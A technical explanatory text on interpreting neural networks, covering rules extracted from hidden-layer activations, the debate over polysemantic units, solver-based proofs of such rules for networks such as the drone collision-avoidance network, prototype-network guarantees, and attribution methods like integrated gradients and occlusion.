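Some of the rules' length is unnecessary. The rule for the digit 1 has 15 clauses about at most ten class scores. One clause requires the score for 1 to be above 4.34, and another requires it to be above 5.34, which makes the first redundant. This happens because a tree can split on the same unit several times. For each unit, only the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit matter, so a program could merge the clauses without changing which inputs satisfy the rule.

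Merging would help least where rules are most informative. The eight shortened MNIST rules based on the class scores nearly restate the answer and average 14.9 clauses. Those from the first dense layer, which has 128 units, describe an intermediate step, and the five of them average 31.4 clauses.

If a rule is used only as a detector, nobody has to read it, so 40 clauses would work as well as four as long as it remains precise. TaxiNet's developers ran their centre-line rules on 2,000 pictures, of which 1,822 satisfied the rule for "present" and 79 the rule for "absent". They suggest using such rules while the plane is moving, to reject pictures in which the network has no line to follow.

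The rule is less useful as an explanation of how the network recognises a centre line, because the name applies to the whole rule and not to its individual clauses. The reader learns that a certain combination of activations goes with a centre line, but not what each unit contributes or why one of them has to stay below a certain value.

### Joining rules to cover more pictures

In 2026, Formica and colleagues combined rules from one tree into ensembles to address the low recall of single rules. An ensemble classifies a picture as having the feature if the picture satisfies any of its rules.

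The recall of such an ensemble is the sum of its rules' recalls. A tree sends each picture to only one leaf, so no picture can satisfy two of its rules. The recalls also share a denominator, the number of pictures with the feature. In the earlier example, there were 4,000 such pictures, and one rule found 2,900 of them. If a second rule from the same tree finds the other 1,100, the recalls are 72.5% and 27.5%, and the ensemble's recall is 100%. For rules from different trees, the sum would be too high whenever the rules overlapped.

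Precision does not add up in this way. Suppose that the first rule also picks out 31 pictures without the feature, as before, and the second 221. Their precisions are then 98.94% and 83.27%, and the ensemble's precision is 4,000 out of 4,252, or 94.1%. Each added rule adds its own mistakes, and the later rules tend to be based on fewer training pictures.

With ensembles of the ten broadest rules for each feature, Formica and colleagues got these averages on test data:

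| Network | Recall, one rule | Recall, ten rules | Precision, one rule | Precision, ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 59.55% | 85.31% | 99.72% | 98.83% |
| Lymphoma, first network | 53.86% | 84.68% | 99.59% | 98.91% |
| Lymphoma, second network | 88.84% | 98.72% | 99.63% | 98.24% |

On MNIST, the share of wrong pictures among those picked out rose about fourfold, from 0.28% to 1.17%. They call the loss of precision negligible, but a rise like this could matter for a safety monitor. For one type of lymphoma in the second network, precision fell from 99.57% to 93.51% while recall rose by two points.

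The bigger problem is length. The single MNIST rules averaged about 20 clauses, and the ensembles of ten averaged almost 200. When Formica and colleagues kept adding rules until each ensemble covered 95% of the training pictures with its feature, the average length was 780 clauses. For the second lymphoma network, reaching the same target took only 11.3 clauses. Some networks can therefore be described briefly and almost completely, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

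### Information the network may not use

A rule that predicts a feature shows that the layer contains information about the feature, but not that the network uses that information. Huang and Chang's counting experiment showed this clearly. TaxiNet's rule for light skid marks had 93.4% precision and 95% recall, but the network's estimate of the plane's position might be the same with or without the marks.

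The printed clauses of two MNIST rules are enough to show a mismatch. The rule for 0 ends by requiring that unit 42 in the first dense layer have a sum above −6.06 before the ReLU. A sum of −7 fails this clause and a sum of −5 satisfies it, but the ReLU turns both into zero, so later layers can't distinguish them. The rule for "2 or 7" ends with a similar clause, requiring that unit 118 be above −9.96.

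These clauses helped the tree separate the training pictures, and the rules are over 98% precise on new ones. But the clauses distinguish between activation values that the network treats as the same. Running the tree only on activations after the ReLU would rule out this mistake, but it wouldn't show which of the remaining clauses affect the output.

### Finding a name for a unit

Concept induction works in the opposite direction, from a unit to a description. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a network trained on the ADE20K photo collection to recognise types of scene. For a given unit, a program compares pictures that activate the unit strongly with pictures that don't. It then searches a hierarchy of about two million classes, derived from Wikipedia, for a description that fits the first group and not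 the second. For example, if the first group contains skyscrapers and cottages, the program can choose the broader class "building".

The search has two advantages over a hand-made list of concepts: nobody has to guess in advance what the units respond to, and its explicit logical steps let people trace why it chose a name. But with two million candidates, some names will fit a unit's strongest pictures by accident, as in the CLIP test, so a name needs testing on new pictures.

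Dalal and colleagues test their names statistically on individual units and also check how far the concepts are reflected in the whole layer's activations. They report that the method performs competitively against CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match units with words, and against GPT-4, a language model they asked to suggest names in place of the logical search. They also had people recruited online judge how meaningful the explanations were, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Explanations written by people did best, and those from GPT-4 were easier to understand than those from concept induction.

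They also object to much earlier work on naming units. Showing that pictures of the sky activate a unit does not establish that the unit means "sky", because rivers and skyscrapers may activate it too. In the terms used for rules, such a test measures the recall of "if this unit is active, the picture shows sky" but not its precision.

Recall and precision can differ greatly. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pictures show sky, and that a unit is active on 90% of those and on 30% of the rest. The unit is active on 180 pictures with sky and 240 without, so the rule "if the unit is active, the picture shows sky" has a recall of 90% but a precision of only 43%. Someone who checked only the pictures with sky would think "sky" was an excellent name for the unit, because they would not see the 240 other pictures that activate it.

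To deal with this, Dalal and colleagues give each name an error margin, which estimates how likely a picture that activates the unit is to match the name. They checked the margins against data from a study with online participants. An error margin is more useful than a name alone, but it depends on how common the concept is. If 600 of the 1,000 pictures showed sky, the same unit would have a precision of 82%. A margin measured on one collection of photos may therefore be far off for another.

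Dalal and colleagues aren't surprised that units respond to several things. They think a network may well express specific information through groups of units that are active together. If that is right, conditions on several units are more likely to match things people can name than single units are.

### Does one unit have one meaning?

For several years, the prevailing view was that the conditions often don't match things people can name. Anthropic (2023) argued that single neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the standard example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

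The leading explanation was superposition. A network may need to represent more features than it has units, so it uses a pattern across several units for each feature and lets the patterns overlap a little. For example, a layer of four units has six possible pairs, so it can represent six features if each turns on a different pair. "Unit 1 is on" is then true for three unrelated features, while "units 1 and 2 are on" picks out one. However, the patterns can be ambiguous when features occur together. If all four units are on, the picture might contain the features for pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or for 1–3 and 2–4. This matters less if features are rare and there are many units, because the patterns can then overlap much less.

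A unit can also respond to several features without any superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose one feature raises two units by 1 each, and another raises the first unit by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Both units respond to both features, but there are only as many features as units, so half the sum of the two activations gives the first feature exactly and half the difference gives the second. A decision tree can only approximate such sums in steps, as with the slanted boundary in the two-pixel network. This may be one reason some rules need 30 clauses.

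In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked on the original InceptionV1 studies. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the unit that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape they share.

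Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1. The original has almost no easily interpretable units in its last layer. With changes to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had units for broader categories, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for different kinds of car. Their units didn't mix unrelated things, although superposition predicts that they would. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

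The retraining experiment is the strongest evidence here for image networks, because it changes the architecture while holding size and data fixed. But "easily interpretable" is a matter of judgement, and Cammarata says the 90% figure changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what one counts as a single thing. The essay is offered as a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings.

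Most of the other recent evidence comes from language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to untangle the first one's activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that most of its neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, though some were polysemantic.

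In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap published a related result from Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what activates a neuron in a language model and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Anthropic's earlier work had helped to establish the opposite view.

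A neuron can have one clear effect on the output without having one meaning or being a good detector of any one topic. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The effect is easy to name and the same in both contexts, but the rule "if this neuron is active, the text is about the Bible" would fail on texts about passwords.

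Likewise, if the InceptionV1 unit does detect a V shape, it has a single meaning, but the rule "if this unit is on, the picture shows a cat" is no more precise. Someone who wants a rule for cats would have to add a second unit, perhaps one for fur, or settle for a rule about V shapes.

Clear units don't guarantee short explanations either. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open language models must keep per token, or piece of text, to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%) but far more of them (about 286,000 against 14,000). A rule with 20 clauses can describe only a small part of what such a model does, even if every clause is clear.

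For image networks, the direct evidence comes from InceptionV1 and Cammarata's retrained versions of it. It gives some reason to expect readable units in networks with newer designs, but less reason to expect them in the late layers of older ones, since Cammarata found that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained. None of these studies covered TaxiNet, YOLOv4-Tiny or the small MNIST networks from which researchers have extracted most of their rules.

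Whether a condition matches something people can name also depends on the kind of activation it uses. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in a transformer's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each block reads and adds to, but not in the neurons inside the blocks. Vision transformers have both kinds of activation. The CLIP rules used 1,024 activations for each position in the picture, the width of the residual stream in the larger versions of CLIP, so those conditions probably tested the numbers least likely to have single meanings.

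In the model Tigges and colleagues studied, most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and these were also the easiest to describe. If image networks are similar, "unit 12 is above 3.1" may have a clear name even when "unit 12 is on" doesn't. But a tree puts its thresholds wherever they separate the training labels, which may be well inside the range of weak activations. It therefore helps to check a name against pictures that only just satisfy the condition, as well as those that activate the unit most.

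## Can a condition be proved to hold for every input?

Testing a rule on new pictures can show that it is usually right, but not that it is always right. The MNIST rule for 5 made no mistakes on the test pictures, but some other picture might satisfy all its thresholds and get a different label. A program called a solver can sometimes rule this out. It takes a list of requirements and either finds an input that meets them all or proves that none exists.

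### What the solver looks for

To prove the rule "if a is on and b is off, the prediction is class 1", one has the solver search for an input where a is on, b is off and class 2 scores at least as high as class 1. If the solver finds such a counterexample, the rule is false. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds for every input. If it runs out of time, the rule is neither proved nor disproved. A rule that predicts one of ten digits takes nine searches, one for each of the other digits.

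The earlier hand calculation already showed that this rule has no counterexample. The threshold rule "if a is above 0.5 and b is at most 4, the prediction is class 1" has one, and a solver would return an input such as (2.05, 1.45).

Gopinath and colleagues used the solver Reluplex in 2019 and its successor, Marabou, in 2025. Both work with linear equations and inequalities. Weighted sums fit this format, but a ReLU follows one formula when it is on and another when it is off. In the worst case the solver has to check every combination of on and off states, and *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) explains that n units have 2^n of them. The drone network has 300 hidden units and therefore up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

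An on/off condition makes the search easier because it fixes the state of each unit it includes. To pass such a condition to Marabou, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, replace the ReLU of each unit that must be on with two linear constraints: the unit's output equals its weighted sum, and that sum is at least zero.

A solver can only check a conclusion written as a formula about the network's output. It can check that the prediction is 5, but not that the prediction is correct, because nobody has a formula for what a 5 looks like. For the same reason, it can't prove a rule about a visible feature such as a shadow on a runway. Gopinath and colleagues had this problem with their aerofoil network, where the rule was about estimates within 0.192 of the true value. The true value for a new input is unknown, so they used the solver to check a weaker claim,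 that the output stays within 0.192 of the range seen for the training inputs that satisfy the condition.

A proof also does not show that the network relies on the condition. A solver would prove the earlier rule about unit e, even though unit e has no effect on the output.

### Why fixed on/off states give convex regions

Some conditions are much easier to prove than others because the inputs that satisfy them form a convex region. This means that if two pictures are in the region, every blend of the two is in it as well. Gopinath and colleagues show that a condition has this property if it fixes the state of every unit that feeds into the units it names. The argument goes layer by layer:

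1. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Requiring it to be on or off puts the picture on one side of a flat boundary.
2. Once all the first-layer units have fixed states, the ones that are off pass on zero and the ones that are on pass on their sums unchanged.
3. A unit in the second layer therefore adds up weighted sums of pixels, which gives another weighted sum of pixels. Fixing its state adds another flat boundary.
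4. The same holds for every later layer, so the whole condition is a list of linear inequalities about pixels, and any region bounded in this way is convex.

A condition on a later layer alone leaves the earlier units free, and its region need not be convex. In the two-pixel network, "d is off" is true for (3, 1) and for (−3, 3) but false for (0, 2), which lies halfway between them. The region consists of three convex pieces, one for each combination of earlier states that allows d to be off: a and b both off, only a on, or both on. (If only b is on, d is always on.)

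A condition generally has one piece for each combination of unit states in the earlier layers, though many pieces are empty. In the drone network, the four layers before the fifth have 200 units in total, so a condition on the fifth layer can have up to about 10^60 pieces, which makes it hard to prove.

### Loosening a condition or repairing it

Gopinath and colleagues find a provable condition by starting from a single input. They record the state of every hidden unit for that input and use the solver to check whether those states alone guarantee the prediction. If they do, the method drops the requirements on the last hidden layer's units, checks again, and continues layer by layer towards the input until the proof fails. It then restores the requirements on the last layer it dropped and tries to remove them one unit at a time. The number of solver calls is at most the number of layers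 plus the number of units in the largest layer.

For the input (1, −1), the method starts with "a on, b off, c on, d off". The condition still holds for every input after freeing c and d, but not after freeing a and b together. Freeing only a leaves "b is off", which fails because (−1, 0) produces a tie, and freeing only b leaves "a is on", which fails on (4, 3). The result is "a is on and b is off". The decision tree found the same condition from five inputs, but this method also proves it.

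Rules from a decision tree have the opposite problem, since they are broad but may be false. When the solver finds a counterexample to a rule, Gopinath and colleagues tighten the rule. They first add every unit in the layer that has the same state for all the supporting inputs. If the proof still fails, they fix the whole layer to its states for one supporting input, and if that fails they discard the rule. Another option is to add the counterexample to the data and grow the tree again, but this may take many solver calls.

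### Proofs for the drone network

Gopinath and colleagues proved a version of the broadest fifth-layer condition for "clear of conflict" within five minutes, after two rounds of tightening. The version they used in later proofs fixes 48 of the layer's 50 units. The original condition had a support of 109,417, but they give no figure for the tightened one, which may cover far fewer inputs.

They also proved all 3,600 of the narrower conditions on raw inputs, which took the solver a minute each on average.

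The fifth-layer condition was also useful as a stepping stone. Suppose that an engineer wants to prove that the advice is "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The solver can first prove that all such inputs satisfy the fifth-layer condition, which involves only the first five layers, and then that the condition guarantees the advice. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three safety properties:

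| Property | Direct proof | Proof using the fifth layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | no result after 12 hours | 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | about 5 hours | 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

For the second and third properties, the condition covered only part of the region (5,276 of 7,618 training inputs for the second), so the researchers had to check the rest separately. They ran these checks in parallel and report the time of the longest one, so the total computing time was higher than the time in the table. Even so, they proved the second property, which the direct method did not.

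### How much of MNIST do the proofs cover?

In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues used Marabou to check two of their MNIST rules. It proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds. For the rule for 2, it excluded the rival digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes.

These proofs cover only some of the pictures that satisfy the rule. Prophecy records the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and of each activation in the layer, across the training pictures that support the rule. The solver searches only within these ranges. If none of the 4,332 pictures that support the rule for 5 has ink in a certain corner, a new 5 with one grey pixel there falls outside the ranges, and the proof doesn't cover it.

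The solver proved that, for every picture in the box, the score for 5 is higher than each of the other nine scores. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) The rule's limits on the ten scores already guarantee this for every other digit except 9, so only the comparison with 9 needed a real search.

If the search fails, Prophecy shrinks the box. It sets the layer's activations to those of one supporting picture, and if that isn't enough, it fixes the pixels to that picture too. The last step always succeeds because the only picture left is one the network already labels as the rule predicts. A rule that Prophecy "proved" may therefore be proved only for that picture, so readers need to know which step produced the proof.

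Geng and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that a proof doesn't have to restrict inputs to a box. For each digit, they required a unit to be on if it was on for at least 99% of the training pictures of that digit, and off if it was on for at most 1%. They ignored the other units. For the digit 1, they used Marabou to prove that every input satisfying this condition gets the label 1. The condition holds for 959 of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1, or 84%.

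A looser condition, which included only the units that had the same state in every training picture of a 1, covered 99% of the test pictures, but the proof failed. Even when Geng and colleagues limited the search to small changes to one picture, Marabou could exclude only two of the nine rival digits. The stricter condition is also hard to read because it spans all the layers. The networks in this experiment had four or six layers of 256 units, so one condition can name hundreds of units.

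Many of those units are unnecessary. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) drop units one at a time, leaving each one out if Marabou can still prove the rule without it. In one example, they consider a region of the drone network's inputs where the right advice is "weak left". Boxes around three reference inputs covered 4.2% of the region. A condition learned from the whole region covered 26.4%, and dropping the unnecessary units raised this to 32.4%, which still left about two thirds of the region without a guarantee. For VGG-19, a large image network, they could only estimate which units matter, because a formal check was impractical.

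### Pictures that carry a guarantee

Heatmaps usually come without a guarantee, but Gopinath and colleagues proposed two kinds of picture that have one. Both start from a condition that the solver has proved.

The first is an under-approximation box, which gives a range for each pixel and lies entirely inside the convex region. Any picture whose pixels all stay within their ranges therefore satisfies the condition. Prophecy's box does not guarantee this, because it surrounds the supporting pictures and may include others that violate the condition. A linear program finds the under-approximation box by maximizing the total width of the ranges while requiring every inequality to hold in the worst case.

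For "a is on and b is off", the supporting inputs are (1, −1) and (0, −1). The method doesn't let the ranges extend beyond the supporting inputs, so the widest possible box has x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 equal to −1. The condition requires x1 − x2 to be above zero and x1 + x2 to be at most zero. Within the box, x1 − x2 is at least 1 and x1 + x2 is at most 0, so the whole box satisfies the condition.

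Gopinath and colleagues drew such boxes for a small MNIST network with ten layers of ten units. They show three training digits next to versions with every pixel set to the bottom, middle, or top of its range, or to a random value below or above the middle. The network is certain to give each digit and its versions the same label. For conditions on a hidden layer, they drew boxes for five of the convex pieces, which show the same digit in different handwriting. Another box surrounds a 1 that the network misclassifies as a 2. It contains many more images with the same error, which developers could use to retrain the network.

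Some of these guarantees are very narrow. Of the 22 input-region conditions that Gopinath and colleagues list for this network, ten had a support of twelve or fewer training pictures.

A pixel can also have a narrow range without being more important than pixels with wider ranges. For example, the condition "b is off" requires x1 + x2 to be at most zero. If pixels range from −1 to 1, one possible box allows any value for x1 and fixes x2 at −1. Another does the reverse, and a third allows both pixels to range from −1 to 0. All three have the same total width, so the program may return any of them, even though the two pixels affect the condition equally.

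The second kind of picture shows a minimal assignment, which is a set of fixed pixels that guarantees the condition holds whatever the other pixels are, with no pixel that could be left out. To find one, the method fixes every pixel at its value in a given input image, then frees the pixels one at a time. After each step, the solver checks whether the condition must still hold.

In one test on the drone network, the method showed that once the distance and the two angles had certain values, the speeds of both aircraft made no difference to a second-layer condition for "clear of conflict". Domain experts confirmed that this was a valid property of the network, which they hadn't known about.

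The result depends on how much the free pixels may vary. For the input (1, −1) and the condition "a is on and b is off", fixing x2 is enough if x1 must stay between 0 and 1. If x1 can take any value, both pixels must be fixed, because x1 = 2 turns b on. The earlier map with a zero baseline highlighted only x2 for a similar reason.

The same picture can also have several minimal assignments. Suppose pixels range from 0 to 1, the input is (1, 1) and the condition is "b is on". Fixing either pixel is enough, so the method returns x1 or x2 depending on which pixel it tries to free first. Someone who sees only one of these results could wrongly conclude that the other pixel doesn't matter.

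### Faster proofs for larger networks

A solver can check a given set of pixels with a single query, but finding a minimal set takes many, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out. Freeing pixels one by one takes 784 queries for an MNIST picture, and each query gets harder as the network grows. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of these queries with a quick calculation of upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs. The bounds are not exact, so the method may keep pixels it could have dropped, but its guarantees still hold.

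The bounds also make it possible to free many pixels at once. Suppose the predicted class leads by at least 5 points before any pixel changes, and each of three pixels can reduce the lead by at most 1.5. Together they can reduce it by at most 4.5, so all three can be freed. An ordinary solver's yes-or-no answers about single pixels would not justify this, because two pixels that cannot change the label alone may still change it together.

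Boumazouza and colleagues used this approach to produce what they describe as the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on the small colour photos of the CIFAR-10 collection. Their guarantee applies only to changes within a chosen range, such as a slight shift in brightness for each free pixel. If the range is narrow enough, no allowed change affects the label, and the set of necessary pixels is empty. The highlighted pixels therefore depend partly on the chosen range, so the range should always appear with the picture.

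### Guarantees for prototype networks

Even a perfect guarantee about pixels is hard for people to use, so Soria and colleagues moved the guarantee to the hidden layer in their 2025 paper on prototype networks. These networks compare each part of a picture with stored parts of training pictures, called prototypes. A prototype's activation measures its best match anywhere in the picture, and each class score is a weighted sum of these activations. The original design, ProtoPNet, shows a fixed number of the best-matching prototypes as the explanation for a prediction.

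An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the hidden layer that are true of the picture and guarantee its predicted class. In the simplest version, the facts are the activations of the best-matching prototypes, so no other prototype has a higher activation than those listed. The algorithm adds prototypes from the best match down. After adding each one, it works out the worst case for the predicted class and stops if that class would still win.

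The penguin example shows how this works. The classifier gave the first bird these activations:

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

If the explanation lists only the royal beak, the other prototypes can be anywhere from 0 to 8. In the worst case for "royal", the first three are at 8 and the crests at 0, so "emperor" wins by 216 to 120. The algorithm then adds the next-best match, the emperor's neck patch at 3, which limits the remaining prototypes to at most 3. "Royal" now wins by 95 to 81 even in the worst case, so the explanation is complete. It needed to include the bird's weak signs of being an emperor penguin, which an explanation listing only evidence for the winning class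 would leave out.

Because the last step is a weighted sum, this calculation needs no solver. Soria and colleagues applied it to ProtoPNet models for seven datasets and counted how many prototypes each explanation needed on average:

| Dataset | All pictures | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
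| CIFAR-10 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Only the MNIST average is below ten, so an explanation that shows the ten best matches usually doesn't rule out a different prediction. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original explanations for these models are misleading. This may be too strong, because the worst case allows any mix of activations within the limits, including mixes that no real picture would produce, and some of the length comes from that conservative assumption. But those who present ten prototypes as the reason for a prediction still need to prove that claim, and the explanation alone doesn't prove it.

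On every dataset where the sample included incorrect predictions, they needed longer explanations than correct ones. An explanation's length could therefore serve as a warning that the prediction is unreliable, even when the explanation is too long to read.

Soria and colleagues also tried a more detailed version, which lists how far parts of the picture are from particular prototypes. Each distance limits others. For example, if a part is at distance 2 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the part is between 3 and 7 away from the second. The algorithm adds distances until the prediction is certain, then removes any it doesn't need. For birds that the network classified correctly, the explanations averaged 671 distances. For misclassified birds, the explanations needed all 98,000, which amounts to describing the whole hidden layer.

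The number of prototypes an explanation needs depends heavily on the network's design. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other prototype networks, including PIP-Net. On the bird photos, explanations for PIP-Net needed 18 prototypes on average, compared with 314 for a newly trained ProtoPNet, and PIP-Net was almost as accurate (82.7% against 83.9%). PIP-Net has few non-zero weights and no negative ones, so most prototypes can't affect a given class. The standard deviation was 38, so some of its explanations are much longer than the average.

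Eighteen prototypes are few enough to inspect one by one. But Soria and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that prototypes have no direct link to human concepts. The labels "royal beak" and "neck patch" in the penguin example are there only to help the reader. In a real network, someone would have to work out what each prototype responds to.

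## How is each pixel's impact on a hidden unit computed?

A solver can prove that certain pixels guarantee a condition, but this is slow and doesn't rank the pixels. Attribution methods give every pixel a score, and most of them are much faster. They are best known for explaining class scores, but they can also explain a hidden unit. If we delete everything after unit c in the two-pixel network, c becomes the only output of a smaller network, so any method that explains outputs can explain it.

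Captum, a software library of attribution methods, has separate versions of many of them for scoring inputs by their contribution to a hidden unit. Its *Algorithm Descriptions* call this "neuron attribution" and use "layer attribution" for scoring hidden units by their contribution to the output.

The user has to specify the unit. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of channels, and each channel is a grid of units that apply the same formula at different places in the picture. In an example from Captum's *Neuron Attribution*, a layer has 12 channels of 32 by 32 units, and the user picks a unit by its channel, row and column. A map for a whole channel needs a single number as its target, such as the sum of the channel's activations, which includes every place where the channel responds, or their maximum, which includes only the place where it responds most strongly.

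For the input (2, −3), the two-pixel network gives a = 5, b = 0, c = 2.5 and d = 0. The methods below all score each pixel's impact on c, but they measure different things.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient measures how fast the target t changes when pixel i changes slightly:

score of pixel i = ∂t/∂xᵢ

Around (2, −3), b is off, so c = 0.5 × (x1 − x2) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.5). One backward pass gives the gradient for all pixels, and it requires no baseline. But the gradient measures how sensitive c is to each pixel, rather than how much each pixel contributes to c. Here it has the same magnitude for both pixels, although x2 is further from zero.

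Multiplying by the pixel's value turns the gradient into an estimate of how much the pixel adds to the target, compared with a value of zero:

score of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂t/∂xᵢ

This gives 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 for x1 and −3 × −0.5 = 1.5 for x2. Sankaran (2026) points out in *Saliency Maps* that a pixel whose value is zero always gets a score of zero. In MNIST, where the background is zero, blank pixels therefore get no credit, even if a unit responds to the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

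Both formulas use only the gradient at the input, which can be zero even if the pixel matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both formulas assign x zero impact, although f would be 0 if x were 0.

Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline picture x′ to the actual picture x:

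score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂t(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program blends the two pictures in small steps, computes the gradient for each blend, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough. In their example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and x gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in f.

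The scores always add up to t(x) − t(x′). This property, called completeness, helps catch mistakes. For example, the formula in Sankaran's course notes omits the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). For unit c with a baseline of zero, that version would give scores of (0.5, −0.5), which add up to 0 instead of 2.5.

With the factor included, integrated gradients give (1.0, 1.5), the same as gradient times input. The two methods agree because the example network has no added constants. Without them, scaling the whole input up or down doesn't switch any unit on or off, so the gradient is the same all along the line from zero to the input. Most real networks have added constants, so the two maps usually differ.

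The scores depend on the baseline. If it is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the scores become (0.33, 2.17). Both maps add up to 2.5 because unit c is off at both baselines, but x1's share of the total falls from 40% to 13%.

For hidden units, Captum uses a baseline of zero unless the user supplies another. In Sankaran's code example, zero stands for grey rather than black because the code subtracts an average colour from every pixel before passing the image to the network, which is a common step. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the output score is close to zero. For a condition such as "unit 12 is above 3.1", the equivalent would be a baseline for which the condition is clearly false. If unit 12 is already at 3.0 on the baseline, the map explains only the small rise above 3.0.

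### Covering parts of the picture

Occlusion is the method used earlier for the input (1, −1), applied to single pixels or whole patches:

score of patch w = t(x) − t(x with w replaced)

Setting x1 to zero lowers c from 2.5 to 1.5, a drop of 1.0. Setting x2 to zero lowers it to 0.6, a drop of 1.9. The two drops add up to 2.9, more than c's original value of 2.5, because removing x2 has two effects. It reduces a from 5 to 2, which lowers c by 1.5, and it turns b on, which lowers c by another 0.4. Integrated gradients from zero don't capture the second effect because b stays off along the whole line from zero to the input. Occlusion therefore measures the effect of one particular change, while integrated gradients divide the total change in c among the inputs.

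The user has to choose a patch size and a fill value, and a plain grey or black patch may look like nothing the network saw in training. Prediction difference analysis replaces the patch with plausible alternatives instead. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, designed their version to work for any unit in the network. It has five steps:

1. Select a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and a square of 14 by 14 pixels around it.
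2. Draw ten random fillings for the patch from a statistical model that takes the rest of the square into account.
3. Run the network on each of the ten pictures and average the target.
4. Subtract this average from the target's original value and credit the difference to every pixel in the patch.
5. Repeat for all positions of the patch, and average each pixel's scores over the patches that contained it.

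A positive score means that the patch is evidence for the unit being active, and a negative score means that it is evidence against. If the target is a class probability p, the method compares odds, p/(1 − p), on a logarithmic scale. If a class's probability drops from 90% to 50% when a patch is unknown, its odds drop from 9 to 1, so the score is log₂ 9, or about 3.2. In a picture of a cockatoo, the bird's face was evidence for "cockatoo" and parts of its body were evidence against. Zintgraf and colleagues think the body was evidence for the network's second most probable class, white wolf.

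For hidden layers, they averaged the maps of all the units in a channel. One channel in the middle of the network GoogLeNet responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background. They picked these channels as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how many channels are this clear.

A simpler variant takes replacement values from the same position in other images and does not use the surrounding pixels. For c, we can take them from the five inputs in the earlier dataset. Replacing x1 with each of its five values gives an average c of 2.06, so x1 scores 0.44. Replacing x2 in the same way gives an average of 0.64, so x2 scores 1.86.

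The version that uses the surroundings gives sharper maps, but it assigns little impact to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. A unit that detects plain blue sky might get an almost blank map, because the model would fill each patch of sky with more sky. The method also took 20 to 70 minutes per picture on the hardware of the time. Zintgraf and colleagues found that removing even single pixels had a measurable effect, but the signs of those effects were hard to interpret, and very large patches gave blurry maps.

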